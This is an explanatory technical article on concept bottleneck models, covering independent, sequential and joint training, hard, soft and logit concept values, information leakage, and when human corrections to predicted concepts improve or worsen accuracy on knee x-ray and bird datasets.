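# Concept bottleneck models: training with hard, soft and logit concepts, and when human corrections help

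## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a set of properties, called concepts, that people have named in advance, and then predicts its final answer from those estimates alone. The usual example is knee x-rays, which radiologists use to grade osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. An ordinary neural network predicts the severity grade directly from the pixels, while a concept bottleneck model estimates each sign first and predicts the grade from those estimates. A radiologist who notices that the model has misjudged a bone spur can overwrite that one value and get a new grade.

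People build these models largely because they allow such corrections. But sometimes a correction that is right makes the grade less accurate. Whether a correction helps depends largely on how the builders trained the two steps and on what the first step passes to the second.

### The two parts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and introduced most of its notation in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Let x be the input, c = (c₁, …, cₖ) the true values of k concepts, and y the label. The concept encoder g maps the input to predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those values to a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is therefore f(g(x)), and the k numbers in ĉ are the bottleneck because f gets information about the input only through them.

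Nearly all the capacity is in g. Koh and colleagues used large pretrained image networks for it, while f was a small three-layer network for knees and a single linear layer for a second task, bird identification. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept and add a loss that pulls each unit towards the annotated value of its concept. Builders can fit g and f separately, one after the other, or together. In each case they need concept annotations only for training, because g predicts the concept values at test time.

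Task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) gets the label right. Concept accuracy is how often g(x) gets the concepts right, averaged over the concepts. (For graded quantities such as arthritis severity, researchers report the typical size of the error instead.)

For a yes/no concept, g outputs a logit, an unbounded score that is positive when the prediction is closer to yes and negative when it is closer to no. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), turns a logit ℓ into a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88. The builder decides whether f receives the logit (2), the probability (0.88) or a hard yes (1), and this choice affects how well corrections work.

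### What a correction does

An intervention, or correction, replaces one or more predicted concept values with values that someone supplies, leaves the other predicted values alone, and recomputes the label. For a single concept j, the new prediction is f(ĉ₁, …, cⱼ, …, ĉₖ). The encoder does not run again and no weights change.

In an invented example, a label predictor computes severity as half the bone-spur grade plus half the joint-narrowing grade. The encoder grades both signs 2, so the severity is 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an imaging artefact and changes its grade to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.

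Correcting a concept helps most when the concept is easier to judge than the label. For example, many people can tell whether a bird's wings are black but can't name the species. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that an expert can also give the model a hint before it makes any mistake, for example by telling it that the x-ray shows bone spurs. Changing a concept's value can also answer what-if questions, such as whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had not found the joint space too narrow. In most experiments, an oracle, which is a program that looks up the annotated value, makes the corrections instead of a person.

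An intervention changes the concept values that the model uses to predict the label. It does not change the patient or simulate the effect of doing so. Koh and colleagues consider a case where swelling tracks the arthritis grade closely but does not cause it, so inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause osteoarthritis. A label predictor can still use swelling as evidence, and replacing a wrong swelling value with the true one can still improve the predicted grade. A concept therefore has to be informative about the label but need not cause it.

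### Complete and incomplete concept sets

Since f receives only the concepts, its accuracy depends heavily on whether the list includes enough of them. A concept set is complete if the true concept values contain all the information about the label that the input contains. Espinosa Zarlenga's example of an incomplete set comes from an animal classifier whose concepts do not include "scales". The photograph may show the scales plainly, but a label predictor that receives only true values for stripes, fur and so on has no good way to recognise a reptile.

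There are two formal versions of this in the literature, and they differ slightly. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero: once the concepts are known, seeing the input as well tells you almost nothing more about the label. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a set incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0, that is, when any uncertainty about the label remains after the concepts are known. The identity

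H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | X, C)

shows where they part. The last term is uncertainty that neither the concepts nor the input can remove. If two radiologists would give the same x-ray different grades, that term is positive however many concepts one adds, and the stricter test counts the set as incomplete. The looser test seems the better one for judging a bottleneck, because it charges the concepts only with what a model looking at the full image could have used.

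*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) predates both and gives a more practical measure. It scores a set of concepts by the best accuracy any predictor can reach from the concept scores alone, scaled so that random guessing gets zero.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a task will need. The reptile example simplifies what happens when concepts are missing, since predicted concept values can carry information that the true values lack. Researchers call this leakage.

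### Knees and birds

Two datasets recur throughout this literature, and each has quirks that affect what a "true" concept value means.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study. According to the NYU Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* entry, it enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and x-rayed both knees every year. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard severity score. They started with 18 clinical features and dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training images. The remaining ten are graded rather than yes/no, and cover bone spurs at four sites, hardened bone at the same four sites, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. A single radiologist scored the spurs and the hardening, so the oracle's answers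 for eight of the ten concepts reflect one person's judgment.

The study's readers had scored most of the features only in people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, and the dataset has zeros for everyone else. This left the concept set slightly incomplete, because it could not separate most grade-0 knees from grade-1 knees. Koh and colleagues therefore merged those two grades, which leaves four levels, 0 to 3.

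The birds come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). Online workers marked 312 yes/no attributes on each photograph. These attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The annotations are noisy because the workers were not birders and only one of them judged each attribute in a given photograph. One worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous.

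Koh and colleagues cleaned up the annotations with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are annotated with black wings, for example, all crows get black wings. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species have after the vote. Every bird of a species now has the same concept values, including females and young birds that look different, and birds whose wings are out of view. The concepts also identify a species exactly if no other species has the same 112 values. This makes CUB a rather easy test for a bottleneck. The knee data are closer to ordinary data because two knees with the same grade can have different concept values.

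Concept accuracy can also be much higher than task accuracy. When Koh and colleagues trained g and f together on the bird data, the model got 3.1% of concept labels and 19.9% of species labels wrong. Part of the gap arises because a typical attribute is absent far more often than present, so a model that predicted "absent" every time would score well on concepts. In addition, getting a few of the 112 attributes wrong can be enough to confuse two similar sparrows.

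### Two designs that do not allow corrections

Other models also output concepts and can look much like bottleneck models from the outside. In a multi-task model, one network predicts both the concepts and the label from shared internal layers. The label is not computed from the concept outputs, so overwriting "bone spur" does not change the predicted grade. In Koh and colleagues' comparison, the multi-task model got the species wrong for 16.2% of bird images, against 17.5% for a standard network and 19.9% for the best bottleneck model. The ability to make corrections therefore came with almost four percentage points more error on birds, but no loss of accuracy on knees, where the best bottleneck models did slightly better than the multi-task one.

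The other design leaves a finished network as it is and adds a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the network's internal activations. One problem is that the activations may not encode the concept. Koh and colleagues' probes got about 9% of bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. On knee concepts, the typical error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottleneck models. But I think the harder problem would remain even with a perfect probe.

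A probe finds a combination of neurons whose activity correlates with bone spurs. It does not show how to alter the activations so that only the network's representation of the spur changes, and without that we cannot test whether the network's grade depends on the spur.

### Where the idea and the labels come from

Researchers used this design before it was called a concept bottleneck model. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as hair colour and eyewear, then compared the classifiers' scores to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Labels were the main expense even then, and the team collected over 125,000 of them from online workers in a month for under $5,000. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and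 Harmeling (2009) used 85 attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which the system had a description but no training images. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than these early systems. Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020 with modern networks and made corrections central to it. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), covers more than 100 works, over 80% of them exclusively about images.

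Most applications have no concept annotations, and much recent work tries to do without them. Knab and colleagues distinguish choosing the concepts from determining which inputs have them. Human experts can do both, but increasingly a language model does the first and a vision-language model, which can score how well a phrase fits a picture, does the second. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) gives one of the prompts for GPT-4: "List the most important features for recognizing something as a {class}". Filters then remove phrases that are too long, nearly repeat the class name, or match few images in the dataset. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar process for chest x-rays, in which GPT-4o proposes concepts and a vision-language model for medical images labels each x-ray.

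Another approach looks for patterns first. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a pool of features found without labels, for instance by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. The method then adds features to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing each to explain the bottleneck's current mistakes.

Machine-made labels cost less than expert ones but are not interchangeable with them. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), an early example of the approach, acknowledges that generated lists can miss important concepts and recommends using human labels, where they exist, in specialised fields such as medicine. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested three such methods on three datasets and found that the machine's labels can differ considerably from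 the experts', even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The models often predicted the right final label anyway, so task accuracy did little to reveal these differences. The differences are a particular problem for corrections, because if a model learned "joint space narrowing" from similarity scores, a radiologist who overwrites that value may be judging a somewhat different concept from the one the model learned.

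## Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared fitting g and f separately (independent training), one after the other (sequential) and together (joint). The resulting models have the same structure and are about equally accurate on knee x-rays until someone makes corrections.

### The three objectives

The concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted concept values are from the annotated ones, summed over the k concepts. The task loss L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. The symbol Σ denotes a sum over the training examples.

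Independent training solves two separate problems:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

In independent training, only the concept loss changes the encoder g, and only the task loss changes the label predictor f. The label predictor learns from the annotated concept values, so it gets no information about the encoder's mistakes. At test time f receives g(x) instead, a kind of input it was not trained on.

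Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its outputs:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed

Gradients from the task loss stop at the bottleneck, so the label still doesn't influence how g predicts concepts. But f can now adapt to g. For instance, if g is poor at recognising hardened bone, f can give that prediction less weight.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

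f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

In joint training, f still gets gradients only from the task loss, but g gets them from both losses. Training can therefore move a predicted concept value away from its annotation if this lowers the task loss by more than it raises the concept loss, weighted by λ. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

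| Scheme | Losses that change g | Losses that change f | What f receives in training | What f receives at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept | task | true concept values | predicted values |
| Sequential | concept | task | predicted values from a frozen g | predicted values |
| Joint | concept and task | task | predicted values from a changing g | predicted values |

For yes/no concepts, Koh and colleagues passed logits to f in their sequential and joint models. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues passed probabilities to f in their joint models. In their independent models, f learned from 0s and 1s but received probabilities at test time.

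### Accuracy without corrections

The next table gives the errors Koh and colleagues measured on held-out data. The knee columns show root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors more weight. Errors for knee concepts are in standard deviations because the team rescaled each concept before training. The bird columns show the fraction of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
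|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 0.175 | – |

The ordinary network has the same layers as the others, including one with k units, but learns from the task loss alone. Its error was nearly the same without the k-unit layer (0.443 on knees and 0.173 on birds), so that layer's narrowness does not explain why the bottleneck models did worse on birds.

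Unlike independent training, sequential training lets f adapt to the encoder. Sequential training had slightly lower error on knees, but the independent models varied enough between runs (plus or minus 0.024) that the difference may be noise. On birds, the two methods performed the same. Joint training also lets the task loss shape the concepts. Compared with sequential training, it did not improve knee grade predictions, but it reduced the error on birds by over four percentage points.

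Joint training also gave the lowest concept error on birds, even though it allows the model to sacrifice concept accuracy. This may be because the bird concepts are annotated by species, so a model that recognises the species can get every concept right without looking for any of them. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these annotations with online workers' labels for each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. An encoder that predicted only the features visible in each photograph would therefore score about 82%. To reach 97%, it has to predict features that are typical of the species but not visible.

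Other experiments have found the expected trade-off. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests, joint training put more information about the species into the concept values but lowered concept accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025), models trained independently or sequentially predicted 96.5% of bird concepts correctly, compared with 92.4% for jointly trained models.

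The advantage of joint training on birds also disappeared when the backgrounds became misleading. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, giving each species one type of background in training and a different one at test time. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for both the independent and joint models and 49.6% for the sequential model. Many species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and the encoders were less likely to rely on any of them. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to give this protection.

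### How concepts can save training data

On the knee task, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data was roughly as accurate as an ordinary network trained on all of it. There was no comparable reduction in the data needed on the bird task, where the joint model and the ordinary network were more accurate than the independent and sequential models at every dataset size. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network when data were scarce.

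Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case that suggests how a bottleneck can reduce the training data needed. The input is d independent, normally distributed numbers. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². An independent bottleneck fits two linear regressions, one from inputs to concepts and one from concepts to label. The ordinary model fits one regression directly from inputs to label.

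The input does not reveal either kind of noise, so even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ_C² + σ_Y². The excess error is what a fitted model adds to this because it had to estimate its weights from limited data. As the number of training examples n grows,

(excess error of the bottleneck) / (excess error of the ordinary model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, k/d = 0.01. If the label noise variance is 4 and the concept noise variance is 1, the bound is (0.04 + 1)/5 = 0.208, so the bottleneck model has at most about 21% of the ordinary model's excess error.

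The ordinary regression estimates 1,000 weights from labels that carry both kinds of noise, with a total variance of 5, so its excess error is about 5,000/n. The bottleneck also has 1,000 inputs, but it estimates their weights from the concepts, whose noise variance is only 1, and this contributes about 1,000/n. The label noise affects only the ten weights of the second regression, which add at most 40/n. Much of the benefit disappears if the concepts are the noisier annotations. Swapping the two variances raises the bound to about 0.80.

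The ratio can make the benefit look larger than it is. With 100,000 examples, the total squared errors are about 5.05 and 5.01, because both include an error of 5 that neither model can remove.

The result depends on several strong assumptions:

- All the relationships are linear, and the input affects the label only through the concepts, so the concept set is complete.
- The concepts respond to separate directions in the input, with equal strength. (In matrix terms, the weights from inputs to concepts satisfy BᵀB = I, and the weights from concepts to label have length 1.)
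- The bottleneck's two regressions use separate datasets of n examples each, while the ordinary model gets one dataset of n.
- There are far more examples than inputs.

Knee x-rays are far from meeting these conditions, so the bound illustrates how concept annotations can reduce the data needed but does not explain the knee x-ray result. The bound also applies to predictions made without corrections.

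### Why the ranking changes under correction

Koh and colleagues used an oracle to correct the knee concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, roughly halving the squared error.

With no corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models, but with all ten concepts corrected it was the best. On birds, corrections also worked best with independent training, although Koh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had to use a makeshift method to correct logits in the other models.

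They explain the crossing by the concept values that the label predictor f was trained on. Once an oracle has corrected every concept, f receives true values. The independent model's f was trained on true values, while f in the sequential and joint models was trained on predicted ones, which have a different distribution. Without corrections, f receives predicted values, so the independent model is the one whose input differs from its training data.

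An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all knees have hardened bone, and these are exactly the knees with severe arthritis. Bone spurs are a good but imperfect clue, because spurs and hardening are either both present or both absent in 90% of knees. The encoder always predicts spurs correctly but predicts hardening correctly only 70% of the time, whether or not there is a spur.

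- If f learns from true values, it uses hardening alone. It is right for 70% of knees without corrections and for 100% when a radiologist corrects both concepts.
- If f learns from predicted values, it uses the spur, because the predicted spur is a better guide to severity than the predicted hardening. It is right for 90% of knees without corrections. It is also right for 90% with them, because it gives no weight to the hardening value that the radiologist has just corrected.

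So adapting f to the encoder's weaknesses improves f's predictions without corrections but makes f less able to use the true concept values. This problem is more serious in practice because people often most want to correct the concepts that the encoder predicts worst.

The mismatch does not matter in the linear setting of the previous section if there is enough data, because f ends up with the same weights whether it learns from true or predicted concepts. The encoder predicts the average concept value for a given input, and a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sum. The two curves would not cross in that setting. The mismatch matters in the example because its concept and severity predictions are all-or-nothing, and it can matter in neural networks because they contain many nonlinear steps.

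Another result from Koh and colleagues suggests that mismatch only partly explains how much corrections help. When they replaced the three-layer label predictor for knees with a linear one, corrections helped less, although accuracy before correction was about the same. This happened even in independent models, where f had learned from true values. They could not explain why. The grade may depend on combinations of signs, which a linear f cannot represent, and errors in the predicted concepts may hide this weakness until someone corrects them.

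In sequential training, f learns from the concept values that g predicts, and the task loss cannot distort the concepts. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, call this a compromise that also avoids a mismatch between training and test, which seems a little generous. If f learns from predictions on the same images that g was fitted to, those predictions will usually be more accurate than the ones f receives for new images. That may be why sequential training did no better than independent training on birds. Human corrections are also still a problem, because they give f true values when it was trained on predicted ones.

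The values can differ in meaning as well as in distribution. Saralajew and colleagues consider an encoder whose score for "curved beak" follows other signs of the species. A label predictor trained on this score will use it as evidence about the species as a whole. If someone then looks at the beak and corrects the score, the label may not change sensibly, because the correction is only about the beak. They found that encoders trained on the species-wide values used the head to predict concepts of the body, wings and tail, but they did not test corrections.

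### Later comparisons

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared the three schemes again and added a joint model that passes probabilities to f. On the bird data, corrections generally helped most with independent training, as before.

They also used SkinCon, a medical dataset of 3,230 images of skin disease, to predict from 22 concepts whether a condition was benign or malignant. Here, correcting concepts made the sequential model and both joint models worse on average, whichever rule they used to choose which concepts to correct. They tried four values of λ between 0.01 and 5, but none fixed this. The joint model already had a low error before any corrections.

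Shin and colleagues suspect that the 22 concepts leave out too much and that the predicted values made up for this through leakage. If so, a correction replaces a value that carries useful extra information with one that does not. Independent training prevents f from learning to depend on the extra information, but it cannot add what the concepts lack. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on birds, largely because of the species-wide annotations, but left it at around 29% on SkinCon.

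Accuracy can also fall partway through a series of corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports pronounced dips for jointly trained models with soft concepts when an oracle corrected groups of concepts in random order, and also attributes these to leakage. But joint and independent models gave similar results when Chauhan and colleagues tested ways of choosing which concept to ask a person about, using bird photographs, knee x-rays and chest x-rays.

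Joint training still appeals to model builders who care mainly about accuracy. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which uses bottleneck models to detect anomalies in images, chose joint training because it consistently outperformed independent and sequential training.

Another argument for letting the task loss shape g is that the concept labels may be wrong. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that enforcing noisy labels too strictly can carry the annotators' errors into the bottleneck. It adds that training on concept labels alone does not guarantee clean concepts, since an encoder can confuse two concepts that usually occur together.

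Park and colleagues measured the effect of noise by randomly corrupting training annotations. The table shows their results on birds as percentages of correct answers.

| Scheme | Species, 20% noise | Species, 40% noise | Concepts, 20% noise | Concepts, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50.3 | 4.0 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| Sequential | 59.3 | 6.1 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| Joint | 69.2 | 50.1 | 78.4 | 57.3 |

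Joint training is far more robust to noise when judged by species accuracy alone. The same pattern appeared on a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, where joint models were right 81.7% of the time at 40% noise and independent models 41.9%. However, the concept columns show that the joint model predicts concepts poorly at that noise level. Shin and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the concept values in the bird data are "absent", so a model that always answered "absent" would get more concepts right than the joint model did. The joint model can still identify many birds, but it does so through values that have little to do with the concepts they are named after, so a person reading those values would have no sound basis for correcting them.

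Independent training does not solve this problem, because f learns directly from the corrupted annotations. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept in their independent bird models, accuracy was 99.8% with clean training data, 95.7% with 20% noise and 53.1% with 40% noise. The 53.1% is well below the 74.3% that the clean model reached without corrections.

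## Hard, soft and logit concept values

With any training scheme, builders must also choose whether the label predictor f receives logits, probabilities or 0s and 1s. This choice affects the model's accuracy and what value a person must enter to correct a concept.

### The same predictions in three forms

Suppose the encoder produces the following logits for "black wings" on three photographs.

| Photograph | Logit | Soft value (probability) | Hard value |
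|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.998 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |

The soft values come from the sigmoid, and the hard values come from a threshold at 0.5.

The sigmoid loses no information, because the logit can be recovered from the probability as ln(p/(1 − p)), but it squeezes large scores together. Logits of 0 and 2 become probabilities that differ by 0.38, while logits of 6 and 8 become probabilities that differ by 0.002. This matters because f is often linear, meaning it multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results. Photograph A's wings contribute six times as much evidence as photograph B's when f uses logits, but only about 1.4 times as much when it uses probabilities.

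The threshold discards all information about confidence. Photographs A and B get the same concept value, although the encoder's confidence was very high for one and fairly low for the other.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) compared hard values with probabilities on an artificial task in which each example is generated from three hidden random numbers. The concepts record whether each number is positive, and the label records whether the first two add up to more than zero. When the first two numbers have opposite signs, the concepts do not determine the label. Jointly trained models got 77.8% of labels right with hard values and 98.4% with probabilities. Presumably the encoder's probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 when a number is far from zero, so they pass f rough information about the number's size. The true concept values do not contain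 that information, so this is leakage. On the bird data the gap was smaller, with 67.1% of species right for hard values and 73.0% for probabilities.

Thresholds also complicate joint training. A threshold is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero and the task loss cannot adjust the encoder through it. Independent and sequential training don't have this problem because they never train the encoder on the task loss. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) avoids the zero gradient with a straight-through estimator, which outputs a hard 0 or 1 in the forward pass but uses an approximate gradient in the backward pass.

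Another way to get hard values is to draw them at random. For photograph B, each draw gives 1 with probability 0.73 and 0 otherwise. The label predictor makes one prediction per draw, and the model averages these predictions. The average over many draws depends on the probability, so sampling keeps some of the information about confidence that a threshold removes.

### Conflicting names

Researchers use "soft" and "hard" in several ways. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use the words to describe both how concepts are encoded and how the model is trained. Their hard models use binary values and independent training. Their soft models use probabilities and their logit models use logits, both with joint training.

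Other authors use their terms only for the encoding, but they disagree about which encoding each term names. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses "soft" for a bottleneck made of logits. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues use "soft" for logits or probabilities and "hard" for random draws. Shin and colleagues use "soft" for probabilities and "hard" for thresholded values, and treat random draws as a separate category. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call models that use probabilities "fuzzy" and models that use thresholded values "Boolean".

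As a result, comparing "hard" and "soft" models may also mean comparing independent and joint training. It is clearer to use the words only for the values that f receives, which are 0 or 1 in a hard model and probabilities in a soft one. By this definition, some independent models, such as Chauhan and colleagues', are not hard.

### Writing in a correction

Hard and soft values are easy to correct. The corrector writes 1 if the bird has black wings and 0 if it does not. Graded concepts such as bone spurs are also straightforward, because the radiologist's grade and the predicted grade are on the same scale once both are rescaled in the same way.

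A concept label of 0 or 1 has no natural equivalent as a logit. Using the label itself as the logit would be wrong, because a logit of 1 means a probability of about 0.73 and a logit of 0 means complete uncertainty, not that the concept is absent. The logit for a probability of exactly 1 is infinite. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the general problem. The model defines how to compute a concept from its internal value, but not how to compute the internal value from a concept.

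Koh and colleagues therefore took substitute values from the encoder's logits on the training images. To mark a concept as present, they used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits, and to mark it as absent, they used the 5th.

The percentile makes a large difference to what f receives. In an invented example, one training image in ten shows a bird with black wings. The logits for those images are spread evenly between 0.5 and 6.5, and all the other images have lower logits. The 90th percentile is then 0.5, the 95th is 3.5 and the 99th is 5.9. If the birds in photographs A, B and C all have black wings, correcting the concept changes the input to f by these amounts:

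| Photograph | Hard | Soft | Logit, 90th percentile | Logit, 95th percentile | Logit, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (logit 6) | 0 | +0.002 | −5.5 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| B (logit 1) | 0 | +0.27 | −0.5 | +2.5 | +4.9 |
| C (logit −0.4) | +1 | +0.60 | +0.9 | +3.9 | +6.3 |

A linear f multiplies each change in a concept's value by that concept's weight. For photograph C, using the 99th percentile instead of the 90th makes the same correction seven times as strong.

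The encoder was already right about photographs A and B. Confirming a correct prediction has no effect with hard values and adds a little confidence with soft values. With logits, it can weaken the evidence. A person who confirms that the bird in photograph A has black wings lowers that concept's logit from 6 to 3.5, the 95th percentile. The same can happen with other images, because 5% of training images always have logits above the 95th percentile.

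The rule also treats "present" and "absent" differently when a concept is rare. Koh and colleagues report that the average bird concept is present in about 10% of cases. If the encoder ranks the images well, the 95th percentile is then a typical score for a bird that has the concept, while the 5th percentile is an extreme score for a bird that lacks it, since only about 6% of such birds score lower. The problem is worse for the rarest concepts. An attribute found in only ten of the 200 species, the fewest that Koh and colleagues allowed, is present in about 5% of photographs. Its 95th percentile falls near the boundary between birds with the attribute and birds without it, so the value used for "present" may indicate little more than that the attribute is possibly there.

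One answer from a person can also set several concept values at once. Koh and colleagues assumed that a person would name the wing colour once, which marks that colour as present and the others as absent. If a body part was out of view, they marked all its concepts as absent. Shin and colleagues later found that this practice can make correct predictions wrong.

### Other stand-ins for a true logit

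One alternative is to pick a probability close to 1 and convert it to a logit. The result still depends on an arbitrary choice, because probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to logits of about 2.9, 4.6 and 6.9.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared several such rules on the bird data. They set corrected concepts to 0 or 1 under one rule, or very close to those values where the model needed finite logits. They used 0.05 or 0.95 under another rule, and Koh and colleagues' percentiles under a third. They scored each rule by the area under the intervention curve, scaled from 0 to 1. This score is roughly the task accuracy averaged over different numbers of corrected concepts.

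For an ordinary bottleneck model, the rule for choosing the written value hardly mattered. Correcting the concepts with the least certain predictions first gave scores of 0.955 for 0 or 1, 0.951 for 0.05 or 0.95, and 0.955 for the percentiles. However, the label predictor f in these models receives random draws of 0 and 1. The written value only sets the probability of each draw, so a value of 0.95 still gives the right draw 19 times out of 20. A label predictor that takes logits directly receives the written value itself, so the choice of rule could affect it more.

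The rule mattered much more in one of the models Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. These models add a module to a trained bottleneck model to estimate how the logits of different concepts vary together, so that correcting one concept also shifts related ones. The size of the shift depends on how far the corrected logit is from the predicted one, so a poorly chosen value also affects other concepts. In a version trained with corrections that used values close to 0 and 1, the score was 0.971 when the test corrections used the same rule and 0.904 when they used percentiles. Correcting to 0.05 or 0.95 also gave 0.971, so somewhat softer values did not lower the score. The percentile rule may have done so much worse because rare concepts have low 95th percentiles.

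Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a rule that works only in models with such a module. It chooses the logits that best fit the person's answers within a range that is plausible under the model's predicted distribution, and it never moves a logit away from the true answer, so it could not lower photograph A's logit from 6 to 3.5. This rule was not clearly better than the others. No rule was best in every case, and writing in 0 or 1 usually gave the best task accuracy or close to it.

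### How the encodings respond to correction

To test their suspicion about the percentile rule, Koh and colleagues trained a second joint bird model with the same concept weight λ, but passed probabilities instead of logits to f.

Without corrections, the species classification error was 0.199 with logits and 0.224 with probabilities. A suspected reason is that the sigmoid's squashing makes the model harder to optimise. Corrections improved the probability model, where the oracle could set a concept to 0 or 1 directly, but did not improve the logit model.

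This experiment supports the suspicion about percentiles but does not settle it, because changing the encoding changes both how corrections are written in and what the two parts of the model learn. A label predictor trained on probabilities has only received values between 0 and 1, so a corrected value is at the edge of the range it was trained on. A cleaner test of the percentile rule would keep one trained logit model fixed and vary only the values written into it. Whatever the explanation, using probabilities instead of logits on this dataset lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points when nobody intervened, but made corrections useful.

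Shin and colleagues compared soft, thresholded and sampled concept values, changing only the input to f at test time. They used five random draws per image for the sampled version. As expected, thresholded and sampled values started with higher error than soft ones.

In a model trained on probabilities, part of that difference could arise because f receives an unfamiliar kind of input. This can't fully explain it, because Shin and colleagues report the same pattern across training schemes. In independent training, f learns from 0s and 1s, so thresholded values should suit it better than probabilities. Rounding an uncertain prediction to 0 or 1 seems to be harmful in itself.

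The gap closed as the oracle corrected more concepts. It has to close eventually, because all three versions pass the same 0s and 1s to f once every concept is corrected. Correcting the least certain concepts first closed it much faster than correcting concepts at random, probably because the threshold distorts those concepts most. It changes a probability of 0.55 by 0.45 but changes a probability of 0.98 by only 0.02, so correcting the least certain concepts first removes most of the difference. Hard values are therefore less of a disadvantage if people can correct a few well-chosen concepts.

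*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that some builders prefer hard models because they are easier to correct and do not leak. With probabilities or logits, f can use the exact score as evidence. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with logits than with probabilities.

### Adding to a score instead of replacing it

A correction can also adjust the encoder's score rather than replace it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a model with unbounded concept scores and no ordinary label predictor. One encoder scores the concepts in an image, another scores the same concepts for each class name, and the model chooses the class whose scores best match the image's.

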